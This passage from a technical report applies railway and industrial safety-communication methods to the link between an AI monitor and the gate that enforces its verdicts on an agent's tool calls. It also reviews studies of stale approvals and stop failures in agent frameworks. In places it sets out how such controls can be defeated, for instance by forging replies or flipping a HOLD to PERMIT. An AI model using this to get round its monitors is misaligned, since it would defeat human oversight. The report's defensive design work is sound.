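3. If the verdict is STOP, enter the safe state at once, regardless of the message's number and age.
4. Compare the sequence number with N. If it is N or lower, discard the message. If it is higher than N + 1, enter the safe state, because a message is missing. If it is exactly N + 1, store it as the new N.
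5. Subtract the time stamp from the local clock. If the message is more than two seconds old, or its stamp lies in the future by more than the clocks' tolerance, discard it.
6. Restart the five-second time-out.
7. For a HOLD, keep the matching call waiting for a person. For a PERMIT, find the waiting call with the same fingerprint, check the age of the PERMIT once more, release the call and delete the PERMIT so that it can't release another.

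Whenever the time-out expires, gate-7 enters the safe state. It leaves that state only after a restart procedure in which it and the monitor agree on a new starting number.

The third step treats STOP differently because an unnecessary stop is usually safer than a missed one. As a result, anyone who can replay an old STOP can halt the session, which harms availability. If such replays are frequent, the designers may decide to apply the later checks to STOP as well.

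A replayed PERMIT, number 1842, arrives a day after the original, when the agent has just proposed the same command. Its check value, identifiers and fingerprint are all correct, but the signs of life alone have raised N by 43,200 since the original arrived, so gate-7 discards the message at step 4. If a short counter had rolled over and the number happened to fit, the message would still fail the time stamp check at step 5.

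**A lost STOP.** Suppose that the monitor sends a STOP while a long job is running, and the queue loses it.

| Number | Message | Sent | Received | Reaction of gate-7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | sign of life | 14:03:08.0 | 14:03:08.1 | accepts it, N = 1843 |
| 1844 | STOP | 14:03:08.5 | never | none |
| 1845 | sign of life | 14:03:10.0 | 14:03:10.1 | expects 1844, enters the safe state |

For 1.6 seconds after the monitor sends the STOP, gate-7 cannot detect that anything is wrong. When number 1845 arrives, gate-7 can detect that a message is missing, but not whether it was a STOP or a sign of life, so it has to treat the missing message as a STOP. A single lost sign of life will therefore also stop the session. A more lenient gate-7 could hold new calls and request the session's current state from the monitor, but any job already running would continue in the meantime.

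**A late HOLD.** A HOLD that arrives late does no harm if it is the first answer to a call, because the call is still waiting. Lateness matters when the HOLD is meant to withdraw a PERMIT the monitor has already sent. If the HOLD takes 40 seconds but the signs of life arrive on time, the next sign of life reveals the gap within about two seconds, and gate-7 enters the safe state. If all messages are stuck, the time-out puts gate-7 in the safe state within five seconds of the last valid message. In both cases the call has already started, and a short command may have finished.

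**Two swapped verdicts.** The monitor sends a PERMIT numbered 1860 and corrects it with a HOLD numbered 1861, but the HOLD arrives first. Because 1860 was due next, gate-7 detects a gap and enters the safe state, so the PERMIT has no effect when it arrives. Without the gap rule, gate-7 would accept the HOLD, set N to 1861 and discard the PERMIT as old. The gap rule stops the session needlessly if the two verdicts concern unrelated calls, such as listing a directory and running a test. Gate-7 could instead wait a fraction of a second for the missing number, but it would then have to process both verdicts before starting any call. Otherwise, the PERMIT could release the command just before the HOLD cancels it.

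### When the last message is lost

Sequence numbers revealed the lost STOP only because another message followed it. If a STOP is lost and the monitor then crashes before sending another message, there is no gap in the sequence numbers at gate-7, and only the missing signs of life reveal the failure.

Losing the final message is especially dangerous in event-driven sending, where a message goes out only when something changes, because no other message carries the same information. In cyclic sending, the sender transmits the current state at fixed intervals whether or not it has changed, so the next message replaces a lost one and a long silence triggers the time-out.

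NEN's text applies this to trains on a secondary line that receive commands over a public radio network. An emergency, such as an obstacle on the track, occurs on average once in 10,000 hours. The network has no guaranteed maximum delay, so the engineers assume that the emergency stop message always comes too late. As a defence, they send messages cyclically and have the train react if none arrives within a set time-out. To keep this kind of accident below 10⁻⁸ per hour, the time-out may fail at most once in 10,000 emergencies. If an agent needed an emergency stop once an hour, the same target would allow one failure in 100 million, which would be very hard to demonstrate for ordinary software.

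Alternatively, the sender can run the timer. The monitor sends a STOP and resends it if no acknowledgement arrives in time, which helps with occasional losses. If the connection is dead, however, the monitor detects the failure but can't stop the agent, because gate-7, which can stop it, doesn't receive the STOP.

The verdicts in the running example have to be event-driven, because each answers one call. Losing a PERMIT is safe if the call has not started. For running jobs, the designers can include the session's state, RUN or STOP, in every sign of life, which turns the state from an event into a cyclic message. They can also issue permits that expire after, say, ten seconds and must be renewed while the job runs. With either method, the job can continue only while valid messages keep arriving. Ordinary code next to the monitor can send the current state, so a language model does not have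 to produce each message.

### OPC UA Safety as a complete design

OPC UA is a widely used industrial standard for exchanging data between machines, and its safety layer has a public specification. OPC Foundation's *7.2 SafetyProvider and SafetyConsumer* sets out the behaviour of the two ends. The provider is the source of the safety data and the consumer is the receiver. If the monitor is the provider and gate-7 the consumer, one cycle runs as follows:

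1. Gate-7 restarts its watchdog (the timer behind the time-out), raises a 32-bit number by one and sends a request with this number and its own identifier.
2. The monitor copies both values into its reply. It adds the safety data, its own identifiers, some status flags and a CRC over all of these.
3. Gate-7 waits for a reply with a changed number. It checks the CRC first, then the identifiers and whether the number matches its latest request.
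4. If everything matches, gate-7 passes the data to its application and starts the next cycle. If no valid reply has arrived when the watchdog expires, it switches to fail-safe values.

The receiver chooses the number, so a reply recorded yesterday will not match today's request. Gate-7 also measures the whole exchange with a single clock, so OPC Foundation requires no clock synchronisation between the two ends. If several replies carry the same number, OPC Foundation notes that the consumer uses only the first one it evaluates. After a restart, the number continues from a stored value or starts from a random 32-bit value, according to OPC Foundation's *9 System requirements (SafetyProvider and SafetyConsumer)*. An old reply is therefore unlikely to match.

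The fail-safe value is binary zero, so a verdict code of zero should mean STOP or "no permission". If a developer numbers the verdicts from zero and puts PERMIT first, every communication failure releases a call.

A detected error doesn't always stop the system. If the last error was longer ago than a set interval, the consumer discards the faulty reply and sends a new request. It doesn't restart the watchdog, so the second attempt has to succeed in the time that remains. If another error occurs within the interval, the consumer uses fail-safe values until a person acknowledges the fault. OPC Foundation's *9.4 PFH and PFD values of a logical safety communication link* sets this interval at 6 minutes for applications up to SIL 2, 60 minutes for SIL 3 and 600 minutes for SIL 4. The SIL 4 limit of one such error in ten hours would be hard to meet with a message queue that delivers some items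 twice after each restart.

The design also checks the type of data. The provider and the consumer each compute a signature from the name of the data structure and the types of its fields, and a mismatch leads to fail-safe values. The specification gives the example of a vector sent in metres to a receiver that expects inches. In an agent deployment, an update might add a fourth verdict and renumber the other three. If the codes are still the same type of integer, the signature detects this change only if the developers also rename the structure.

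When the provider is an AI monitor, it must hold a STOP long enough for the consumer to see it. The two don't run in step, so the consumer may miss a value that the provider shows only briefly. If the provider answers repeated requests with its latest value, it must keep the STOP in place until it has seen the request number change twice, which takes up to two time-outs. The simplest solution is to keep the STOP in force until a person clears it.

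The safety data also flows only from provider to consumer. Gate-7's request has no room for the proposed call, which must reach the monitor intact for the verdict to be meaningful. The specification requires a second provider and consumer pair to send safety data in both directions. The fingerprint comparison can partly substitute for the second pair, but it detects damage to the proposed call only after the monitor has judged it.

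The specification leaves security to the surrounding system. The number, the identifiers and the CRC involve no secret, so an agent that can read gate-7's requests can write a valid reply. Designers who assume a Category 3 channel have to add a keyed code.

### When the monitor needs seconds

For cyclic communication, OPC Foundation's *8 Safety communication layer management* gives an upper limit for the communication's share of the reaction time:

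reaction time ≤ 2 × time-out + receiver's cycle time

The factor of two covers the case where a danger arises just after the monitor has prepared a RUN reply. That reply may take almost a full time-out to arrive, and the next one, which should be STOP, may also take almost a full time-out or never arrive. The cycle time is the interval at which the receiver runs its checks.

The following example compares an industrial link with a monitor whose language model judges the session from scratch for every request. All the inputs are assumptions. The industrial watchdog is set at 50 milliseconds. The model takes four seconds on average, but 1 per cent of its replies take longer than 10 seconds and 0.1 per cent longer than 20. At four seconds per reply, gate-7 sends about 900 requests an hour. The running job deletes 500 files per second.

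| | Industrial link | Model, 10 s time-out | Model, 20 s time-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver's cycle time | 10 ms | 1 s | 1 s |
| Longest reaction time | 110 ms | 21 s | 41 s |
| Files deleted in that time | 55 | 10,500 | 20,500 |
| False stops per hour from slow replies | close to 0 | 9 | about 1 |

With the industrial time-out of 50 milliseconds, the model would never answer in time and the session would stop at the first request. A time-out of 10 seconds stops a healthy session nine times an hour, which few operators would tolerate. A time-out of 20 seconds reduces this to about one false stop an hour, but the agent may then run for 41 seconds after the danger arises. Designers can't get both few false stops and a fast reaction as long as the model's slowest replies take this long.

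Tolerating lost messages also lengthens the response time. The formula for a factory safety controller in Schneider Electric's *Safety Response Time for SLCv2* counts the data transmission time once for the normal case and once more for each lost packet that the system tolerates. If the transmission takes 20 milliseconds in each direction and processing takes 5 milliseconds at each end, the response time is 50 milliseconds with no tolerated losses and 130 milliseconds with two. If transmission took seconds instead, each tolerated loss would add seconds to the response time.

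In a better design, ordinary code on the monitor's machine answers gate-7's requests within milliseconds and reports the model's latest verdict on the session. The time-out can then be two seconds and the cycle time a tenth of a second, so gate-7 reacts to a dead connection or a crashed machine within 4.1 seconds. But this code would keep answering RUN if the model hung, so it needs a second timer that limits the age of the model's latest verdict.

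The separation doesn't make the model faster. If the second timer allows 20 seconds per judgement, a danger that arises just after one judgement begins may go undetected until the next one ends, up to 40 seconds later, and the connection adds up to 4.1 seconds. The worst case is therefore slightly longer than before, but the designers can now choose a different reaction to each failure. A dead connection can stop the session, while a slow judgement only prevents new calls from starting. This removes most of the disruption from false stops, although running jobs continue for longer without a current judgement. STOP messages are therefore useful mainly for long jobs, and a command that can do damage in three seconds needs a PERMIT before it starts.

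Slow judgement also makes the time stamp misleading. In the running example, the PERMIT for "old-builds" is stamped 14:03:07.250. Suppose the monitor last looked at the directory at 14:03:01 and spent the next six seconds on its judgement. Gate-7 receives the PERMIT at 14:03:07.300, calculates an age of 50 milliseconds and accepts it. It then queues the call behind another job, and the deletion begins at 14:03:37. By then the monitor's information is 36 seconds old, and another process may have saved new files in the directory since the monitor looked.

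The request-and-reply design deals with the first of these delays because gate-7 starts its timer before it sends the request, so the measured time includes the monitor's thinking time. The second delay occurs after the message has passed every check. The OPC consumer tests its watchdog again before restarting it, but it can't control what the application does with the data afterwards. Gate-7 has to repeat the age check immediately before it starts the command, as in step 7 of the algorithm. In this case the PERMIT would be almost 30 seconds old, over the two-second limit, and gate-7 would have to request a new one.

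## What the mathematics of undetected errors shows

A safety case must quantify how well the safety code detects corruption, because no check value catches every corrupted message. Suppose a message has 100 bits of content and 32 check bits. Of the 2¹³² possible blocks of this length, 2¹⁰⁰ have check bits that match their content, or one in 2³² (about 4.3 billion). If a fault turns one matching block into another, the receiver accepts the wrong content. Engineers therefore estimate how likely a faulty message is to pass the check, and then how many faulty messages to expect to pass per hour.

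### Counting the errors that a code misses

The usual model of the network is the binary symmetric channel. Its only parameter is p, the probability that a bit flips in transit. This probability is the same for 0s and 1s, and each bit flips independently of the others. With p = 0.01, about 37 per cent of 100-bit messages arrive intact. With p = 0.5, the received bits carry no information about the message.

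Most codes used for error control, including CRCs, are linear. A block whose check bits match its content is a codeword, and in a linear code the sum of any two codewords is also a codeword. The addition is bit by bit without carrying, so 1 + 1 = 0. A fault in effect adds an error pattern to the block, with a 1 wherever a bit has flipped. The result is a codeword only if the error pattern is itself a codeword, so the content of the message makes no difference. The probability of a missed error is the total probability of all error patterns that are codewords:

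P(p) = Σ A(w) · pʷ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʷ, for w from 1 to n

- n is the length of the block in bits, including the check bits.
- w is the number of bits that flip.
- A(w) is the number of codewords with exactly w ones, and therefore the number of w-bit errors that the code misses.
- pʷ is the probability that those w bits all flip.
- (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʷ is the probability that all the other bits arrive intact.

The smallest w for which A(w) isn't zero is the code's minimum Hamming distance, d. The code detects every error of up to d − 1 bits. A CRC with r check bits also detects every burst of errors up to r bits long.

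A small Hamming code, with four content bits and three check bits, has 16 codewords. One consists only of zeros, seven have three ones, seven have four ones and one has seven. The formula becomes:

P(p) = 7p³(1 − p)⁴ + 7p⁴(1 − p)³ + p⁷

The receiver detects all one-bit and two-bit errors. It misses errors in about 7 blocks per million at p = 0.01, and in about 12 blocks per hundred at p = 0.5.

### When 2⁻ʳ is a fair bound

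At p = 0.5, every error pattern has the same probability, 2⁻ⁿ. A linear code with r check bits has 2ⁿ⁻ʳ codewords, and an error goes undetected when its pattern matches any of them except the all-zero one. This gives P(0.5) = 2⁻ʳ − 2⁻ⁿ, which is almost exactly 2⁻ʳ for messages of ordinary length. The result is the same for every linear code with the same n and r.

The value 2⁻ʳ is therefore a fair upper bound if P(p) is never higher at a smaller p than at p = 1/2. In NEN's text, a code with this property is "good". A code is "proper" if P(p) rises steadily as p goes from 0 to 1/2, so every proper code is also good. The small Hamming code is proper.

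Not every code is good. Suppose a 32-bit CRC on a 1,000-bit block misses a single two-bit error pattern, so A(2) = 1. That pattern alone contributes p²(1 − p)⁹⁹⁸, which peaks at about 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ when p = 0.002. This is more than 2,000 times 2⁻³². At p = 0.5 the same code gives the expected 2⁻³², so an engineer who checked only that value would miss the problem.

OPC Foundation's *Constraints on the calculation of system characteristics* shows a similar case, in which the miss probability exceeds the target by several orders of magnitude and does not peak at the highest p. Engineers therefore have to calculate P(p) for every message length in use. If monitor-2 adds a free-text reason to each verdict, the message length varies from call to call, so the designers would have to check every length up to the maximum or put the verdict in a separate message of fixed length.

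The bound also assumes that the check value covers the whole message. If a developer leaves the verdict field out of the calculation, every error in the verdict goes undetected, however many check bits there are.

### Why EN 50159 assumes the worst case

A designer who has measured a low bit error rate could claim a miss probability much lower than 2⁻ʳ. For the small Hamming code, the miss probability at p = 0.01 is about 17,000 times lower than at p = 0.5. But the railway committee recommends claiming nothing lower than the highest value of P(p) for bit error rates below one half.

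The network has its own error-detecting code, which usually removes simple random errors before a message reaches the safety communication layer. The remaining errors tend to come from a severe disturbance or a hardware failure, with many wrong bits in one message. According to NEN's text, no simple models are available for these cases, so the committee uses the worst case of the simple model. For open networks, where designers can't assume any knowledge of the channel's errors, the guidance doesn't let them claim a probability of undetected error below 2⁻ʳ.

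The industrial standard, IEC 61784-3, specifies a bit error probability of p = 10⁻² unless the designer can prove a lower rate, according to *Testbed for Functional Safety-Relevant Wireless Communication Based on IO-Link Wireless and 5G* (Doebbert, Beuster and colleagues, 2023). With a proper code, this default lets the designer assume a lower probability of missing an error than the railway advice does. The railway rule seems the better choice for a monitor's messages, since hardly anyone will have measured bit errors in a cloud message queue.

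The annex to the 2010 railway standard works through an example. A radio network sends a train one 100-bit message per second, or 3,600 per hour, and the engineers assume that every one of them is corrupted. One corrupted message in 100 would authorise the train to enter a particular section of track, and that section is occupied one time in ten. The target for this kind of collision is 10⁻⁸ per hour:

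3,600 × 0.01 × 0.1 × P ≤ 10⁻⁸

P must therefore be below about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per message. If P is 2⁻ʳ for r check bits, at least 29 check bits are needed. The fault tree for this example sets the rate of masquerade messages to zero, although, according to the accompanying text, designers should also consider deliberate attempts.

### From one message to a rate per hour

Engineers have to combine the miss probability with a rate of messages or errors before they can compare it with a SIL's hourly limit. IEC 61784-3 recommends allowing communication one per cent of that limit. At SIL 3, where the limit is 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, communication therefore has a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. In a Siemens lecture, Walter (2025) gives the same limit for PROFIsafe, the safety protocol used with PROFINET.

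A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one failure in about 114,000 years for one safety function. Across 10,000 agents running continuously, each with its own enforcement point, it means one failure in about 11 years. The monitor's wrong judgements, which occur at 10⁻³ per hour in the earlier hypothetical case, count against the other 99 per cent.

The extended method of the current industrial standard first appeared in the third edition, in 2016, when IEC also made the channel model a mandatory part of the standard. The method adds up four residual error rates. As Doebbert and colleagues set it out, the total is:

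total rate = (integrity + authenticity + timeliness + masquerade) × number of connections

The number of connections is the maximum that the safety function may use. The table gives the main factors of each part. Designers can multiply some of the parts by another factor if the protocol has extra checks.

| Part | Hourly rate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | P × v | chance that the code misses an error, times the number of messages per hour (v) |
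| Authenticity | 0 | assumes that each message contains its connection's identifier and that the integrity check protects it |
| Timeliness | 2⁻ᵗ × k × R | chance that a message that is no longer current has one of the k numbers the receiver would accept, with t bits per number, times the hourly rate of such messages (R) |
| Masquerade | 2⁻ᵃ × 2⁻ᵗ × k × 2⁻ʳ × M | chance that a non-safety message happens to have the right identifier (a bits), number and check value, times the hourly rate of such messages (M) |

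In the worst case, R equals v, meaning no message is current. The default for M is one per 1,000 hours for each device.

Suppose monitor-2 sends 1,800 signs of life per hour, gate-7 accepts only one sequence number at a time, and identifiers have 32 bits. The next table does not account for the verdicts or the time stamp check, and it uses 2⁻ʳ as the miss probability. This value is reasonable for a MAC too, because the railway committee rates CRCs and MACs with the same number of check bits as similar in error detection.

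| Part | 32-bit sequence number, 32-bit CRC | 64-bit sequence number, 128-bit MAC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.3 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| Authenticity | 0 | 0 |
| Timeliness | 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Masquerade | 1.3 × 10⁻³² | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷¹ |
| Total per hour | 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

The total in the first column exceeds even the SIL 1 share for communication, 10⁻⁷ per hour. The inputs are very pessimistic, because they treat every message as both corrupted and out of date. Longer fields solve the problem and add only 16 bytes to each message from a software monitor. Those bytes would be harder to accommodate in messages from an industrial sensor with a two-byte payload.

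The masquerade rates are tiny because the formula covers only accidents, not an agent that copies the identifier and the number.

### The OPC UA numbers

OPC UA Safety has only a 32-bit CRC, but designers can use it up to SIL 4. It does this by limiting how many errors a link may have before the link stops working. *OPC 10000-15* (OPC Foundation, 2024) lists release 1.05.04 as the current one. The calculation in that release starts from a conditional miss probability, which is the probability that a faulty message passes the CRC. OPC Foundation justifies the upper limit of 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ by evaluating the CRC numerically for all relevant message lengths and values of p up to 0.5. The 2019 release had the same limit, and the protocol is now an international standard, IEC 62541-15 (IEC, 2025).

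On the foundation's forum, Greulich (2024), in *OPC 10000-15 UA Part 15*, asked why the specification sets the limit at 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ when its own evaluation gives a maximum of about 2.33 × 10⁻¹⁰ (2⁻³²). Christian Eitner replied that the higher value was sufficient and that the formulas would not have to change if someone later wanted to cover longer messages.

The second input is the permitted rate of detected errors. A second error within the set interval triggers the fail-safe values, so a link that keeps working has at most about one detected error per interval. The table shows this rate multiplied by 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰.

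| Highest SIL | Error interval | Permitted errors per hour | Undetected errors per hour | Communication's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 minutes | 10 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 60 minutes | 1 | 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 4 | 600 minutes | 0.1 | 4.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹⁰ |

The results match the limits in the OPC Foundation's *PFH and PFD values of a logical safety communication link*. In each row, one connection uses 40 per cent of the share allotted to communication, so a safety function can have two connections but not three. If the designers of the running example protected both the proposed call and the verdict this way, they would need one connection in each direction, which would use 80 per cent of that share.

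The method uses the rate of detected errors, which the receiver can count, to estimate the rate of undetected errors, which nobody can observe. This works if both kinds of error have the same causes, so that about 2.5 billion errors are detected for every one that is not. A fault that produces only undetected errors adds nothing to the receiver's count, so it never triggers the limit.

### Chance, independence and correct code at the ends

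Even for hardware faults, the railway committee's formulas for closed networks include a safety factor of at least five, because such failures may not be random. The assumption of randomness fits software faults less well. If a message queue shortens every verdict that contains a particular character, the same error recurs whenever that character does. For a given message, the CRC will either detect this error every time or miss it every time, so 2⁻ʳ is only a guess at the chance of a miss before anyone has tested it.

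Independence matters most when engineers multiply probabilities. In the closed-network formulas, the rate of undetected errors from interference is the rate of corrupted messages times the miss probabilities of the network's code and the safety code. With two independent 32-bit codes, the combined miss probability would be 2⁻⁶⁴. If both codes miss the same errors, it is 2⁻³², about four billion times higher. A footnote in NEN's text says that independence "can be very hard to prove" and describes relying on the safety code alone as the more conservative approach.

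The committee also allows designers to halve the number of check bits if the sender transmits each message twice and the receiver compares the copies. Faults affecting both copies must be negligible. This method would be a bad choice for monitor-2 if both copies pass through the same faulty library.

The calculation assumes that the software at both ends is correct. OPC Foundation states that the error interval doesn't affect the failure rates of the components on which the provider and consumer run, and it refers to IEC 61508 for their requirements. If gate-7 has a bug that makes it accept any message with an empty check value, the miss probability for messages that lose their last field is 1, and a longer check code doesn't reduce it.

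Equipment between the sender and receiver can cause a similar problem. The railway committee assumes that a hardware failure in the network can't generate a valid safety code, provided that the code is more complex than the expected failures. But a software proxy may unpack a message, damage a field and repack it with a new CRC, so the receiver can't detect the damage. If only the sender and receiver have the key to a MAC, the proxy can't produce a valid check value, so a MAC is useful even where nobody expects an attack.

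### Encryption beneath the safety layer

Encryption can change the kind of errors that reach the safety communication layer. With some methods, a single flipped bit in the encrypted text scrambles a whole block when the receiver decrypts it, so the safety layer receives a message with one stretch of random bits and the rest intact. The binary symmetric channel doesn't describe this pattern, because it assumes the same error probability p for every bit.

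Doebbert, Merli and colleagues warn in *On the Security of IO-Link Wireless Communication in the Safety Domain* (2022) that an encrypted and authenticated message may be secure while the risk reduction required for a safety integrity level (SIL) is no longer guaranteed. They give the example of a short safety message whose content is completely different after decryption. They conclude that a safety protocol must cope with encryption and with the worst-case bit error probability of 0.5.

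Schiller, Judd and colleagues, in *Enhancement of safety communication model*, propose a remedy that keeps the existing method of calculation. They combine the binary symmetric channel with a second model, in which segments of the message become uniformly random. If q is the probability of such a segment fault, their upper bound has two parts:

- (1 − q) times the highest value of P(p) over the assumed range of p;
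- q times either 2⁻ʳ or the highest value of P(0.25 + 0.5p), whichever is larger.

The expression 0.25 + 0.5p is halfway between p and one half. For a good code, neither P(p) nor P(0.25 + 0.5p) exceeds 2⁻ʳ, so the total can't exceed it either. If designers followed the railway advice and claimed only 2⁻ʳ, that claim still holds under the new model. But a designer with a 32-bit CRC might have claimed 10⁻¹⁵ because p was low. If one message in 100 has a segment fault, the bound rises to about 2.3 × 10⁻¹², more than 2,000 times the claim.

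Some encryption methods, such as stream ciphers, preserve the original channel model. The sender adds a secret sequence of bits to the message, and a flipped bit in the encrypted text flips only the same bit after decryption. However, the railway guidance calls a CRC unsuitable with a stream cipher, because an attacker can add any codeword (a bit pattern with a valid CRC) to the encrypted message. The sum of two codewords is also a codeword, so the CRC still matches after decryption. Someone who knows that the hidden verdict is HOLD could change it to PERMIT in this way without the key. Designers who use a stream cipher to keep the original channel model therefore also need a MAC.

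Messages between a monitor and an enforcement point will often travel over TLS, the usual encryption protocol on the internet. Current versions of TLS also authenticate each piece of data, so a bit flipped in transit normally breaks the connection. The safety communication layer then handles a missing message, using the time-out and the sequence number. Any corruption that still reaches this layer probably arises in software before encryption or after decryption, where no one has a well-founded value for p.

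## Tests of AI systems when monitor messages are lost, late or repeated

The calculations for safety codes start from a rate of faulty messages, but the studies below do not give one for the link between a monitor and an AI agent. They mostly counted something simpler, such as how often an action ran although its approval was out of date or an operator had already stopped the run. Some studies added the railway and factory defences to a robot or a permit system, while the largest study tested the pause and stop functions of existing agent software.

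### Black-channel checks inside a robot

Yen, Huang and colleagues (2026) treat the shared memory inside a robot's computer as a black channel. Their architecture, Jiao, divides the computer into isolated partitions. One runs Linux with the user's applications, and another controls the motors in real time. A separate partition, the Safe IO Cell, acts as a monitor and has its own connections to the motor power, the brakes and the emergency stop. It checks that heartbeats arrive regularly and that commands stay within fixed limits. It can stop the robot without the control software, and an operator must acknowledge the stop before normal operation resumes.

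The isolation software keeps the partitions apart but doesn't check the data they exchange. Every message therefore carries a 32-bit CRC, a sequence number and a time stamp. How the system reacts to an error depends on whether the fault is brief or persistent.

| Failure | Detected by | Reaction to a brief fault | Reaction to a persistent fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | CRC | discard and retry | safe stop |
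| Repetition or wrong order | sequence number | discard | restricted operation |
| Delay | time stamp | restricted operation | safe stop |
| Loss | time-out and heartbeat | retry | the Safe IO Cell takes over |

Graded reactions like these could suit AI agents. After a brief delay, gate-7 could let the agent read files but not change them, instead of stopping the whole session. However, the table has no rows for insertion or masquerade, and none of the three added fields uses a secret key. Jiao seems to rely on the isolation to keep foreign senders out.

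One of its reactions would be risky if applied to a monitor's messages. If the motor partition rejects a parameter update, it continues with the last valid parameters while the Linux side retries. If the update was meant to lower a force limit, the robot keeps the higher limit until a retry succeeds. The equivalent for gate-7 would be to keep using an old PERMIT.

Yen and colleagues measured only timing. They recorded a robot arm's control traffic for ten minutes with isolation and ten minutes without, about 1.2 million frames each time. The control cycle should take one millisecond. Isolation reduced the standard deviation of its length from 12.6 to 2.0 microseconds and the largest deviation from 321.5 to 32.8 microseconds. Steadier timing helps a safety layer because a time-out has to be longer than the normal variation. They did not deliberately lose, alter or repeat any messages and left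 such fault injection to future work, so the reactions in the table have no test results.

### Signed missions and stale approvals

A permit for a robot whose plans come from a language model may have to cover a whole task. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) lets an operator sign a mission that names the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, and an expiry time. Before each action, an authorisation gate checks the signature, the expiry time, the robot's identity and the mission's status in a registry. If any check fails, the gate rejects the action. If a field is missing or ambiguous, it rejects the action or requests clarification, and it must not guess the value.

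This policy is fail-closed, meaning that a failed check blocks the action, whereas a fail-open policy would let it go ahead. AuthGuard-R's trusted components also include an emergency controller, and the system handles emergency behaviour separately from authorisation. This is sensible, because a robot with an expired mission may still need to brake or put down a load.

Protection against repetition depends on the registry's record of completed and revoked missions. If a crash restores an older copy of the registry, a used mission can become valid again without anyone breaking the signature. The same problem arises when a monitor's sequence counter restarts. If a revocation message is deleted before it reaches the registry, the gate will accept the mission until it expires, so a short mission lifetime limits the damage.

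The gate blocked all eleven attacks in a hand-built suite aimed at its protocol and policies. The paper describes its results as preliminary, and the system has not yet been tested in a robot simulator. Its proofs assume a trusted clock and a correctly working gate, so they don't cover the clock errors that a railway safety case would have to address.

An approval can also become outdated because of what has happened since it was given. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents a monitoring system called AgenticRV and tests it on a simulated incident-response agent. The agent may carry out a destructive repair only if it has an approval no more than six steps old and a backup checkpoint no more than three steps old. One monitor checks these conditions, and another checks the destination and text of outgoing reports. The software holds each tool call until both monitors have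 returned a verdict, and blocks the call if either rejects it.

Ferrando ran seven scripted sequences with a total of 34 tool calls, six of which were unsafe. Without monitors, all six ran. With only the report monitor, two unsafe repairs ran, one without approval and one with an approval seven steps old. With only the approval monitor, two unsafe reports ran. Together, the monitors blocked all six unsafe calls and let all 28 safe calls run. In a further check of 35 combinations of ages, the approval monitor permitted the repair exactly when both ages were within their limits.

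The monitor's clock counts steps rather than time, so an approval can stay fresh overnight if the agent does nothing. Ferrando points out that a filter that discards events also makes an approval look more recent than it is. An event lost on the way to the monitor would do the same, so a stale approval can pass as fresh. AgenticRV guards against this by marking a monitor as out of sync when it detects a gap in delivery.

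A second experiment tied each approval to one incident. With the incident identifiers visible, AgenticRV blocked all six unsafe reports and released both safe ones. When Ferrando hid the identifiers from the monitor, an approval for one incident released a report on another. This is the addressing error from the industrial list, and it could let the PERMIT for gate-7 release a call at gate-9. In a third configuration, the monitor could see the reporting tool but not the approvals, so it blocked both safe reports, which reduced availability but not safety.

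AgenticRV's operator can choose a fail-open or fail-closed policy for missing verdicts. A late verdict can't change a decision that AgenticRV has already made, but it may trigger a later reaction. The joint runs recorded no time-outs, late answers or lost deliveries, so their results can't be used to judge how well these policies work. The software's 179 automated tests cover time-outs and late responses, but they check individual functions and do not estimate failure rates.

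### Stop and pause signals in six agent frameworks

Many developers use an agent framework instead of writing their own enforcement point. An agent framework is a software library that runs the model's tool calls and offers functions to pause for approval, cancel a run or set a time limit. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested these functions in six frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

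The basic tests use small programs without a language model. Each program contains a tool that writes a log entry instead of sending an email or taking a payment. Khan decided what would count as a violation before each test, then counted how many times the entry appeared. The table gives the results for the versions he tested.

| Framework | Parallel action runs during an approval pause | Earlier action runs again after the pause | Action finishes after cancellation | Action finishes after a reported time-out |
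|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | yes | yes | yes, if the tool runs in a worker thread | yes |
| LangGraph.js | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | yes | no | yes, if the tool runs in a worker thread | no |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | yes | no | yes, if the tool runs in a worker thread | yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | yes | no | yes, if the tool runs in a worker thread | no |
| CrewAI | has no approval before an action | not tested | yes | no, but the error appears only after the action has finished |

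Khan calls the first failure a sibling leak. Suppose the coding agent proposes two calls in the same step, one to delete "old-builds" and one to email customers that the old versions are gone. The deletion needs approval, so the framework pauses that branch, but the parallel branch still sends the email. If the operator then rejects the deletion, the customers have already received a false announcement.

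In this example, the request to wait arrives intact and on time, but the framework applies it to only one branch. The failure happens after the message is received, so the railway catalogue does not cover it.

The frameworks do apply the pause to later actions in the same branch. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, none of the 363 actions that depended on the approval ran early. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval ran during the pause, while none of the 331 parallel actions in later steps did. Whether running same-step actions during the pause counts as a fault depends on what the developer expected. Khan argues that names and documentation lead operators to expect a pause of the whole run, although the frameworks never formally guarantee one.

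Even if the operator responded faster, the leak would still happen, because the parallel action finishes before the framework returns control to the program that could deliver a rejection. In one demonstration, a real web request reached a local server 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

The second failure resembles repetition, but it can happen even when the message arrives only once. After an approval, LangGraph restarts the paused step from the beginning, so any action earlier in that step runs again. Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK avoid this by storing completed results, and LlamaIndex Workflows restores its progress through the steps.

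A bare acknowledgement of a STOP is not enough, because a tool in a separate thread can keep working and complete its action after the caller is told that the run was cancelled. In the Python frameworks where Khan could compare the two kinds of tool, those written as interruptible asynchronous code stopped cleanly. An operator who sees only the word "cancelled" can't tell which kind was running.

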